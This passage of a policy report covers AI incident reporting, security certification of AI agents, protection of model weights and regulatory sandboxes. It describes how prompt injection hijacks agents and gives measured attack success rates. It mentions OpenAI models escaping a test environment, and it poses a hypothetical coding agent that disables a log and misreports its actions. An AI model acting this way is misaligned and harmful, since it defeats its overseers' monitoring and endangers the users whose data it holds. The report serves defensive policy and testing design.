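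An AI incident reporting system could copy the neutral operator, the limited waiver and the forwarding of reports from companies' internal systems. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead have the same Under Secretary of Commerce receive incident reports, write the rules and license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name protects them because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but an engineer who describes a training run on 100,000 chips has nearly identified their employer. Destroying the original report would also be a mistake if it contained the only logs of a model's behavior.

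The aviation model does not succeed everywhere, either. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined a similar system that NASA runs for railroads, and some of those later left. Wei and Heim suspect that AI companies would be equally reluctant. AI developers compete more on secrets than airlines do, and their staff have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

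### Accident investigation boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. Wei and Heim credit this lack of regulatory power for much of the cooperation the board receives. Manufacturers and airlines also take part to get access to what investigators learn. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can write plainly about causes.

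A board that investigates AI incidents could copy the methods of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but not its pace. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and a full report one to two years later. By the time a full report came out, an AI developer would have replaced the model several times, so an AI board would need to issue warnings while it was still investigating.

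Unlike air crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun the system that failed, provided the developer has kept the model's weights, instructions and tools. Testing a successor shows only whether the successor fails. A reporting law should therefore require developers to preserve the exact system until the investigation ends. Storage is cheap, though developers must guard each saved copy of the weights. Investigators may also need many reruns, because a model's replies vary by chance. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

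The board would also need legal protection from politicians. The closest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 under an executive order. In 2024 it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a theft of officials' emails. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the review board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

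### Crashes, medical devices and missing reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. A similar rule would suit AI well because companies wouldn't have to decide whether their systems were at fault. It could require a developer to report any break-in that happened while its agent was connected to the victim's system.

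The crash counts are harder to use because they depend partly on how many cars a company has on the road and how it learns of crashes. In the first ten months of driver-assistance data, 273 of 392 crashes involved Teslas. Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only when an owner complained. Similarly, an AI developer that reads all its test records would look more dangerous than an equally safe one that reads a tenth of them.

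Companies can also leave facts out of their reports. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Wei and Heim describe an older case in which NHTSA's rules on defect documents were vague and manufacturers denied that defects existed. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were not safety issues.

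The best measurements of underreporting come from medicine. In 1986 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% of cases went unreported, which would mean 60 reports for every 1,000 cases.

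The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year. Manufacturers must file them, and hospitals must also report when a device kills or seriously injures a patient. AI law could copy this rule, so that both Cedar, the invented hospital group, and its vendor would have to report a harmful triage error. But a nurse may never learn that the software ranked a patient wrongly, whereas a broken pump is easy to notice. To find such errors, Cedar would have to compare a sample of rankings with what later happened to the patients.

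Mandatory reporting can change behavior. Wei and Heim cite a study that found identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, breach complaints fell by about 13%.

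### The shared catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number. The nonprofit MITRE runs it with US government money, and hundreds of organizations can assign numbers for their own products. When a supplier announces a fix, its customers can use the number to check whether they run an affected version. People who find a flaw usually tell the supplier privately first, so that a fix is ready before attackers read about it.

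Ordinary flaws in the software around a model already fit this system, including the kind that let OpenAI's models out of their test environment. A shared number and a private warning period would also help with weaknesses in models themselves, but those weaknesses are hard to define. A software flaw usually has a location in the code and a list of affected versions, and a patch removes it. A phrase that gets past one model's refusals may also work on other companies' models, and a reworded version may still work after the fix. Wei and Heim point out that developers often can't repair a safety problem in a model as easily as a security hole. An AI catalogue would therefore have to record the type of attack, the models tested, the success rate on each and the date.

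The catalogue also depends on one payer. In April 2025 its federal contract came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it.

### What exists for AI

The public records of AI incidents mostly depend on journalists or on the companies involved.

| Record | What goes into it | What distorts the count |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incidents monitor | News stories, which software finds and sorts | Harms that reporters never hear of are missing, and one event can appear twice |
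| AI Incident Database | Public submissions that editors review, mostly with news links | Wei and Heim report that most of the top contributors come from civil society groups |
| Companies' own disclosures | Incidents that a company finds and decides to publish | Companies that search harder look worse |
| California's yearly summary | Critical safety incidents that the state has reviewed | The definition excludes most events without deaths or injuries |

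Incident databases built from news stories can show which kinds of harm occur but rarely why, because the stories rarely include the model version, the instructions or the logs. The OECD's common reporting framework would help if agencies and companies used it for their own reports, but a report with only the mandatory items would probably not give an investigator enough detail.

Companies also share some information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see how much the members exchange, and newcomers and hospitals outside the group receive nothing directly. Wei and Heim add that companies need to know how antitrust law treats such exchanges. The clearest case so far of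 one company learning from another came from a public disclosure, when OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests.

California's emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. The first summary may contain very little, because the state decided that the OpenAI hack didn't qualify. If only one or two incidents do qualify, the office will struggle to describe them without identifying the developer. A list of causes and fixes would be more useful than a total number of incidents, and it could also draw on the reports that members of the public submit through the office's portal.

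### Why more reports can be good news

Pilots and others sent the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Far fewer planes flew in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so the drop in reports that year doesn't show whether each flight was safer.

Counts also rise when reporting improves. Suppliers and researchers added about 29,000 entries to the CVE catalogue of software flaws in 2023 and 40,000 in 2024. Part of the increase came from the Linux kernel's developers, who gained the power to assign CVE numbers in February 2024 and issued thousands that year, mostly for flaws that would have existed anyway.

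Reports of AI incidents could rise even as the number of incidents falls. Suppose developers have 100 serious incidents in a year and report 5% of them. The next year, a new law protects people who report, the number of incidents falls to 80, and developers report half. The agency's count rises from 5 to 40.

An agency can partly separate the two effects by asking how much activity each count covers. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs come to about 4 per 100,000. A developer that found 12 in a million runs would have twice as many incidents but less than a third of the rate.

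The agency can also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing reports from different sources. If victims and testers report 10 incidents, and the developer had independently reported 4 of them, the developer probably reports about 40% of incidents. If it reported 20 in all, the true total would be about 50. The estimated total will be too low if both sides mostly notice the same conspicuous cases.

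### Near misses, deception and what a company should have known

The November outline of the revised FRONTIER Act would extend reporting to near misses, deception by a model and incidents that a company should have known about. California is considering similar changes. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and in November the agencies recommended broader incident reporting.

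A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Safety researchers agree that people shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses. The definition needs care, though, because almost any odd output could have caused harm somewhere. A workable rule might require developers to report an event if the model got past every safeguard except the last, and only to keep a record of it if two or more safeguards remained.

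The July text of the FRONTIER Act already covers deception, in nearly the same words as California's law, but only when the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer decides whether a case meets that condition, and most cases would not. For example, a coding agent might switch off a log and then report that the log is running. This would not be close to a catastrophe, but other developers would want to know about it. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model, during real work, disabled monitoring or gave its developer a false account of its actions. Developers could report these cases in batches, with the number of sessions they had checked.

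A duty to report incidents a company should have known about depends on a duty to check for them. OpenAI has proposed a version of this, asking California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Aviation offers a precedent for the "should have known" wording, since the 10-day period for filing an ASRS report starts when the person became aware of the violation or should have.

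The rule could also lead a company's lawyers to advise against searching last year's records, because finding an escape there would prove that the company had missed a deadline. The law should waive penalties for lateness when a company finds an old incident through its own search and reports it promptly, unless someone else had already warned the company.

### Whistleblowers

All of these duties fail if managers decide to say nothing. The main check is then an employee who can safely contact the authorities, and the three states with frontier laws differ in how they treat such employees.

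| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower section in the frontier law | Yes, in force since January 2026 | None; the state's general whistleblower law applies | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Employees it covers | Those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | No special group | Same definition as California |
| Government channel | Attorney general's hotline; federal authorities | No special channel | Attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline |
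| Anonymous channel inside large developers | Required, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors | Not required | Required, with the same updates and reports |

California's statute, like Illinois's, requires monthly updates and quarterly reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these Illinois requirements as going beyond California's. The California statute also keeps a complaint from any director or officer accused in it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

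California's protection, unlike its incident rules, covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer works on, including models below 10^26 operations. A safety engineer at Alder could therefore tell the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from one of the company's two smaller models, even though Alder has no duty to report incidents involving them.

The section protects only a narrow group of people, however. A network engineer who notices strange traffic, but whose job does not involve managing risk, must rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous practice may be legal. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, so the section does not protect staff at outside testing firms. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower protections, but the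 state's general whistleblower law covers independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act, points out that the July text would open a confidential channel for reports but not protect the people who use it. Congress could fix this by copying California's burden of proof and protecting anyone who works on a developer's models, including contractors and outside testers.

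## Security certificates for AI services and their developers

Incident reports describe failures after they happen. A hospital deciding whether to connect an AI agent to its patient calendar needs some assurance beforehand, so its buyers usually ask the vendor for a security certificate.

A certificate could cover either of two dangers. An attacker might turn the agent against the hospital, for example by getting it to reveal who has an appointment at the cancer clinic. Or an attacker might steal the model from its developer or secretly alter it, and then anyone could become a victim. Several certificates at least partly address the customer's security. There is a well-known grading scale for the security of the model itself, but no established certificate.

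### What existing certificates attest

American business customers often ask vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, according to Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, so a report may leave out privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, as Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* explains.

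Around 2010, companies vetted cloud vendors with spreadsheet questionnaires. Large buyers then began to insist on independent SOC 2 reports, and within a few years vendors couldn't win big contracts without one, though no law required it. In *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026*, Rieben (2026) expects AI vendors to face the same demand. Rieben is a partner at Linford, which sells SOC 2 audits.

| Certificate | What an outsider checks | What it leaves out for an AI agent |
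|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The controls a vendor describes for a named service, such as who can log in and how staff approve changes | Whether text that the agent reads can steer it, unless the vendor adds such controls to the examination |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether a company has a working system for finding and treating information security risks; usually valid for three years, with yearly checks | How any particular product behaves |
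| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company manages its AI work properly, including data, bias, transparency and human oversight | How a particular agent behaves under attack |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security controls (323 at the middle of three levels); the provider must keep supplying evidence and report significant changes | Threats specific to agents, because the list of controls is older than they are |
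| EU cybersecurity certification | Whether a product meets a European scheme; the first one, in use since February 2025, covers products such as chips and smart cards | The behavior of AI agents, which the scheme's drafters did not have in mind |

Vendors can extend some of these to AI. Rieben notes that checks on model validation, training data and model versions fit within the existing SOC 2 criteria. Those criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the explanatory points in 2022, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. The added checks help a buyer see whether a vendor keeps track of its models, but they don't involve trying to mislead the agent.

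European certification could become more important because of the AI Act. Under the Act, a high-risk AI system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. An EU scheme designed for agents would therefore have a legal effect that a private certificate lacks.

### How a message becomes an action

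A language model receives its operator's instructions and the emails it reads as one stream of text, so it may treat part of an email as an instruction. A conventional calendar program only stores the email as text. Attacks that exploit this weakness in language models are called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, document or email that the model reads later.

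An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the attacker's instructions and has permission to carry them out. If the agent can only draft replies, it might write an embarrassing draft that a receptionist would delete, but if it can send messages and edit the calendar, it might send the day's patient list to a stranger. An agent with those permissions can also misunderstand a harmless message and cancel the wrong appointment, with no attacker involved.

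Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority tricks it into using its own. The usual controls don't catch this, because the agent logs in with the right credentials, the connection is encrypted, and the log records an authorized account making an ordinary request. A SOC 2 auditor could correctly find that every control worked. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, adds that a tester can list the behaviors of a traditional application, whereas an agent chooses its tools while it runs.

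### How often prompt injection works

The best public measurements of injection attacks are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models involved. In August 2025 Anthropic tested 123 attempted injections against a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defenses and 11.2% with them. That November, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a test by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

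If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99% of the time. The measured figures are lower because some targets resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. A vendor that reports only the average success rate for single attempts hides those weaker targets and leaves out the effect of repeated attempts, though a real attacker can usually send another email.

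Gray Swan also ran a public competition in 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about 3%. Later that year *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and other ways of manipulating models. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

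Newer models may do much better on the same tests. But a certificate based on a fixed list of old attacks would repeat the inventors' mistake, so testers need freedom to adapt their attacks. The certificate should also state how many attempts each tester had.

### Federal guidance on agents

FedRAMP is based on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. Since 2025 NIST has been developing "overlays", which select and adapt those controls for particular kinds of AI system. It plans five: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took that name on October 20, 2026, to match the administration's vocabulary. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. It hasn't yet published drafts of the two overlays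 on agents, which matter most for prompt injection.

The overlays could reach vendors quickly once they are final, because FedRAMP assessors already work from the same catalogue of controls. Until then, a federal agency that buys an AI agent has a detailed list of controls for the cloud service around it but must work out the controls for the agent itself.

Work on AI agent identity is further along. In February 2026, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organizations should identify agents and limit their authority, and received more than 600 responses. A later NIST post said that many of the problems in current deployments have troubled identity systems for decades.

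On October 27 NIST published ten design tenets based on the comments. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, instead of borrowing an employee's password. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. Ordinary code with fixed rules, separate from the agent's decision-making, should approve or refuse each action. The agent should leave a record that it can't alter.

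These tenets limit the damage when an injection succeeds. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but it also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

Two other federal projects are at an early stage, and neither offers a certificate. CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative (2026) aims to produce voluntary guidelines, support open protocols and pay for research into agent security. NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI and gives each recommendation a priority from 1 to 3. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

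### The European baseline

ETSI, an official European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. The standard sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the strength of each provision depends on its verb:

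| Topic | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the system only the access to other systems that it needs to function, after assessing the risk | |
| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Records | Log system and user actions | Analyze the logs for breaches and unexpected behavior |
| Updates | Tell users before changing the model | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
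| Human oversight | Where oversight is a safeguard, build and maintain technical measures that make it work | Build in the ability for people to oversee the system |

A company could conform to ETSI's standard even if its own staff ran every test and nobody read the logs. A public buyer could prevent this by making the standard's recommendations requirements in its contract. ETSI notes that more risk will remain in AI systems than in other software even after a company applies the controls.

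A companion ETSI document explains how to assess a system against the standard, which gives certifiers a starting point. Companies can follow the standard voluntarily, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission lists the standard.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer behind it

The most developed certificate for AI agents is AIUC-1, which a private startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of the controls, such as alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person for review and outside tests for harmful answers at least every three months. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test prompts, and an auditor examines its code, settings and logs.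 The agent has a full review each year and attack tests every quarter in between.

Only a few firms can audit against AIUC-1. Schellman became the first in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba gained full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes customer service software (Sensiba, 2026). In October the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for agents. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The two reviews complement each other, since SOC 2 examines the company that runs the service and AIUC-1 examines the agent.

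The weak point of AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, is its lack of independence. AIUC writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a cybersecurity executive compares this with credit rating agencies, which, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", the vendor decides which agent and which tools to submit.

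AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if their certificates were too lenient. Rune Kvist, a co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that carmakers don't run the independent crash tests on their own cars, and that insurers helped to create both those tests and the UL laboratory. He is right about the history, but UL tested products for insurers and didn't sell the policies. The founders' argument also depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear. When the voice company ElevenLabs bought the first policy linked to the certificate, AIUC said in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) that "leading insurers" were offering the coverage. Insurers also care about harms that lead to claims, and patients who never find out that an agent leaked their appointments won't file one.

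AIUC announced that ElevenLabs' agents had gone through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and described the results as proof of robustness. A buyer would learn more from the number of attacks that succeeded. Publishing that number, and having a body that sells no insurance accredit the auditors, would remove much of the objection to the certificate.

### A certificate for a clinic's scheduling agent

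Suppose that Dogwood, an invented vendor with 15 employees, sells a scheduling agent that uses a model from Alder, the invented leading developer. A clinic with 8,000 patients and 120 appointments a day, part of the Cedar hospital group, wants to buy it. Patients would email or text the agent, which would book, move or cancel their appointments.

| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Dogwood Scheduler 4.2 on a named version of Alder's model, with the instructions and settings that the certifier keeps on file |
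| Tools and data | Free slots and the patient's own appointments; booking, moving and canceling; messages from fixed templates. No medical records or payments |
| Not covered | Dogwood's other products, the clinic's email system, Alder's protection of its model weights |
| Permission control | Code outside the model limits each conversation to the patient whose identity the clinic has checked |
| Human approval | Staff confirm any request to cancel more than one appointment, and every cancellation after the tenth in an hour |
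| Records and recovery | A log that the agent can't change, a daily copy of the calendar, and a switch that cuts off the agent's access at once |
| Permission test | The tester replaces the model with a program that requests every forbidden action. None may go through |
| Attack test | Skilled testers write 300 new messages and may adapt them to what they learn. The agent may not attempt a forbidden action |
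| Expiry | After 12 months, or on the first missed retest |
| Retest triggers | New model version: attack test before the switch. New tool or type of data: both tests. Reworded instructions: 30 of the attack messages, then all 300 if any succeeds. Serious incident or newly published attack: attack test within two weeks |

The permission test matters more than the attack test. If all 300 attack messages failed and were independent, the 3/n rule in the section on testing would give an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sent 50 messages would still have about a 40% chance of hijacking the agent at least once, and adaptive attackers could do better.

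The permission control limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. Unless the code has a bug, the agent can reach only the appointments of the patient in the conversation, whereas without the control it could reveal the appointments of all 8,000 patients or empty the calendar. An attacker could still trick a patient into forwarding a malicious email and losing their own appointment. Someone who impersonates a patient could also gain access, so the clinic's identity check needs a separate test.

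A certifier could even ask for a machine-checked proof of the permission code, since it is short ordinary software.

### What a yearly certificate misses

Suppose Alder updates its model every month and Dogwood switches immediately. Dogwood's certificate dates from January, so by February the clinic is using a version that nobody tested. Customers use the tested version for one month out of twelve.

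To estimate the effect, assume that each update has a 5% chance of making the agent newly vulnerable to injection, that the attack test always reveals the vulnerability, and that Dogwood fixes it before launch.

| Testing schedule | Versions tested in a year | Chance that customers use a newly vulnerable version at some point | Average time they spend using one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 of 12 | 43% | 2.8 months |
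| Quarterly | 4 of 12 | 34% | 18 days |
| Every update | 12 of 12 | None, on these assumptions | None |

Quarterly tests, as in AIUC-1, remove most of the exposure to vulnerable versions, although a third of these customers would still use one for a while. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

Dogwood could also stay on the old version until the new one passes, but only if Alder keeps earlier versions available, which ETSI recommends through versioned access and early previews. Waiting leaves Dogwood exposed when the new version fixes a security problem, so the certificate might let Dogwood switch first in an emergency and test within a week.

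The permission test remains valid after all twelve updates, because it doesn't involve the model. Dogwood needs to repeat it only when the tools, the data or the permission code change.

### Costs for small vendors and false reassurance

Suppose a full attack test costs $20,000, an automated rerun of saved attacks costs $500, and Dogwood has revenue of $2 million a year. Full tests for all 12 of its yearly updates would cost $240,000, or 12% of its revenue. Full tests every quarter, with automated reruns for the other eight updates, would cost $84,000, or about 4%. Either sum would be negligible for Alder. A strict certificate could therefore push small vendors out of the market and leave clinics to buy from the largest companies.

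Alder could test each new version of its model against injection once and pass the results to every company that builds on it, as ETSI recommends. Dogwood would then test only what it had added. Auditors can also reuse evidence. Rieben and Sensiba both say AI checks overlap with examinations many vendors already undergo, although both of their firms sell the two as a package. For an agent that can only read public opening hours, a written list of permissions would probably be enough.

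Cheaper certificates don't help if buyers misread them. Linford & Co describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" report, with a management statement and a list of controls but no auditor. Public registries make such fakes easier to spot. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, began letting companies in its public registry display an AIUC-1 mark. But AIUC-1 covers individual agents, so a vendor with ten agents might display the mark after certifying one. A registry entry should name the certified agent, its version and the date of its last test.

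Some buyers don't know that they need a certificate. Rieben audited a company whose managers said AI rules didn't concern them, but it used three AI systems to screen job applicants, handle billing disputes and score credit. Its only evidence about them was a questionnaire and a contract from the vendor. Cedar should start by listing every agent that can reach its data, including features that suppliers have added to software it already owns.

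Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls on safety and effects on society. A certificate should list which controls the tester tried out and which the tester checked only by reading documents.

### Protecting the model itself

Alder's security certificates may not cover its model weights. The company might hold a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the service it sells to customers while leaving its research cluster, where it keeps unreleased models, outside their scope. A buyer who doesn't read the scope statement could assume that the report and certificate cover both.

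The usual scale for weight security comes from the research organization RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should usually withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
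| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organizations in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of these organizations, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

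One of the simpler protections limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Suppose Alder's model takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If Alder caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap needn't interfere with the service, because ten million replies a day of two kilobytes each need only about 2 megabits a second. Images and video would need far more, so Alder would have to serve them from separate machines.

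When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits of this kind along with more than 100 other controls. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, and not at sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is close to RAND's level 3, which also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale by name and recommends higher levels as models become more dangerous. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a claim to "meet level 3" means little without a named assessor, a date and a list of the systems covered.

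The laws require less than that. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification, but sets no minimum. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Under the code of practice, signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including outsiders and insiders. The ETSI standard calls for "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. In the United States, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the Government Accountability Office audit the protection of model weights, and would have set up federal testbeds for AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NIST's planned overlay for AI developers could one day supply a common list of controls. *Control Overlays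 for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes to connect NIST's existing controls to the agency's guidance on misuse of powerful models.

RAND's definition of each security level includes an attacker's budget, which suggests a way to test a claimed level. For level 2, a regulator could give one skilled tester $10,000 and several weeks to try to break in. Level 3 would take ten professionals, some of whom should start with an ordinary employee's access, and about $1 million, which is 0.005% of Alder's yearly revenue. A successful break-in would disprove the claim, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove it. Level 4 would take about $10 million and skills that few private firms have, so government agencies would probably have to run the test.

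Guarding against tampering requires different checks from guarding against theft. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each model component they share. Customers who download the model can use the hash to confirm that they received the right one. The hash doesn't help if someone corrupted the training data earlier, because the developer would publish a correct hash of a corrupted model. ETSI therefore also requires developers to record where their public training data came from, so that they can trace a corrupted source later.

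RAND's five groups of attackers are all people, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had to get through OpenAI's own network first. A model that can do that might also reach the servers that hold its own weights. A test of weight security should therefore include an attempt by the developer's most capable model to steal the weights, starting from the access its agents normally have. A dummy file of the same size should replace the real weights during the test.

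## Letting new uses start under supervision

A certificate doesn't make an illegal product legal. In Utah only doctors and certain other licensed clinicians may prescribe drugs, so before October 2026 a program that chose a patient's acne cream on its own would have been illegal, however well it performed. Legislators wrote that rule to protect patients from unqualified people, and had no evidence on whether software could prescribe safely.

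Regulators can keep such a rule and wait for better evidence, or legislators can change it for everyone at once. A regulatory sandbox is a middle option in which the regulator relaxes or clarifies rules for named participants, for a limited time, and monitors the results. Many sandboxes also use staged approval, which lets a system act with less human checking as its record grows.

### How a sandbox works

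Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run such a program. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* begins with a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. A second proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, also goes to outside reviewers with clinical and technical expertise. The company then gives the office a demonstration or a working copy that the office can attack. If they agree on terms, they sign a contract, which the office publishes.

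The contract sets out the relief, which may include an exemption from a rule, a cap on penalties, a period such as 30 days to fix violations, or a safe harbor for following the negotiated terms. For companies that only need to know what a rule means, the Utah Legislature (2024) also allows a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how state law applies to an AI product. Utah's first relief agreement, signed in December 2024, was modest. It gives ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers, 30 days to correct any lapse into conversations that require a therapist's license, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

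The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that each agreement with the office covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The agency that enforces the relevant rule must also sign, and the office can end the trial at any time for any reason. Patients keep their right to sue, and a clinical participant needs either malpractice insurance that covers AI or enough money to insure itself.

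Participants report to the office every month. The office also expects a public report each quarter that compares how often reviewers disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other. In pilots where the AI starts new treatments, a severe patient injury must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full review by doctors.

When the agreement ends, the old rule applies again. A company with a good record can ask for a change in the law, and the office reports its findings to legislators every year. If legislators do nothing for three years, the company has to stop offering the product even if it worked.

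### Sandboxes in the EU, the UK and the United States

| Program | Status in December 2026 | What a participant gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
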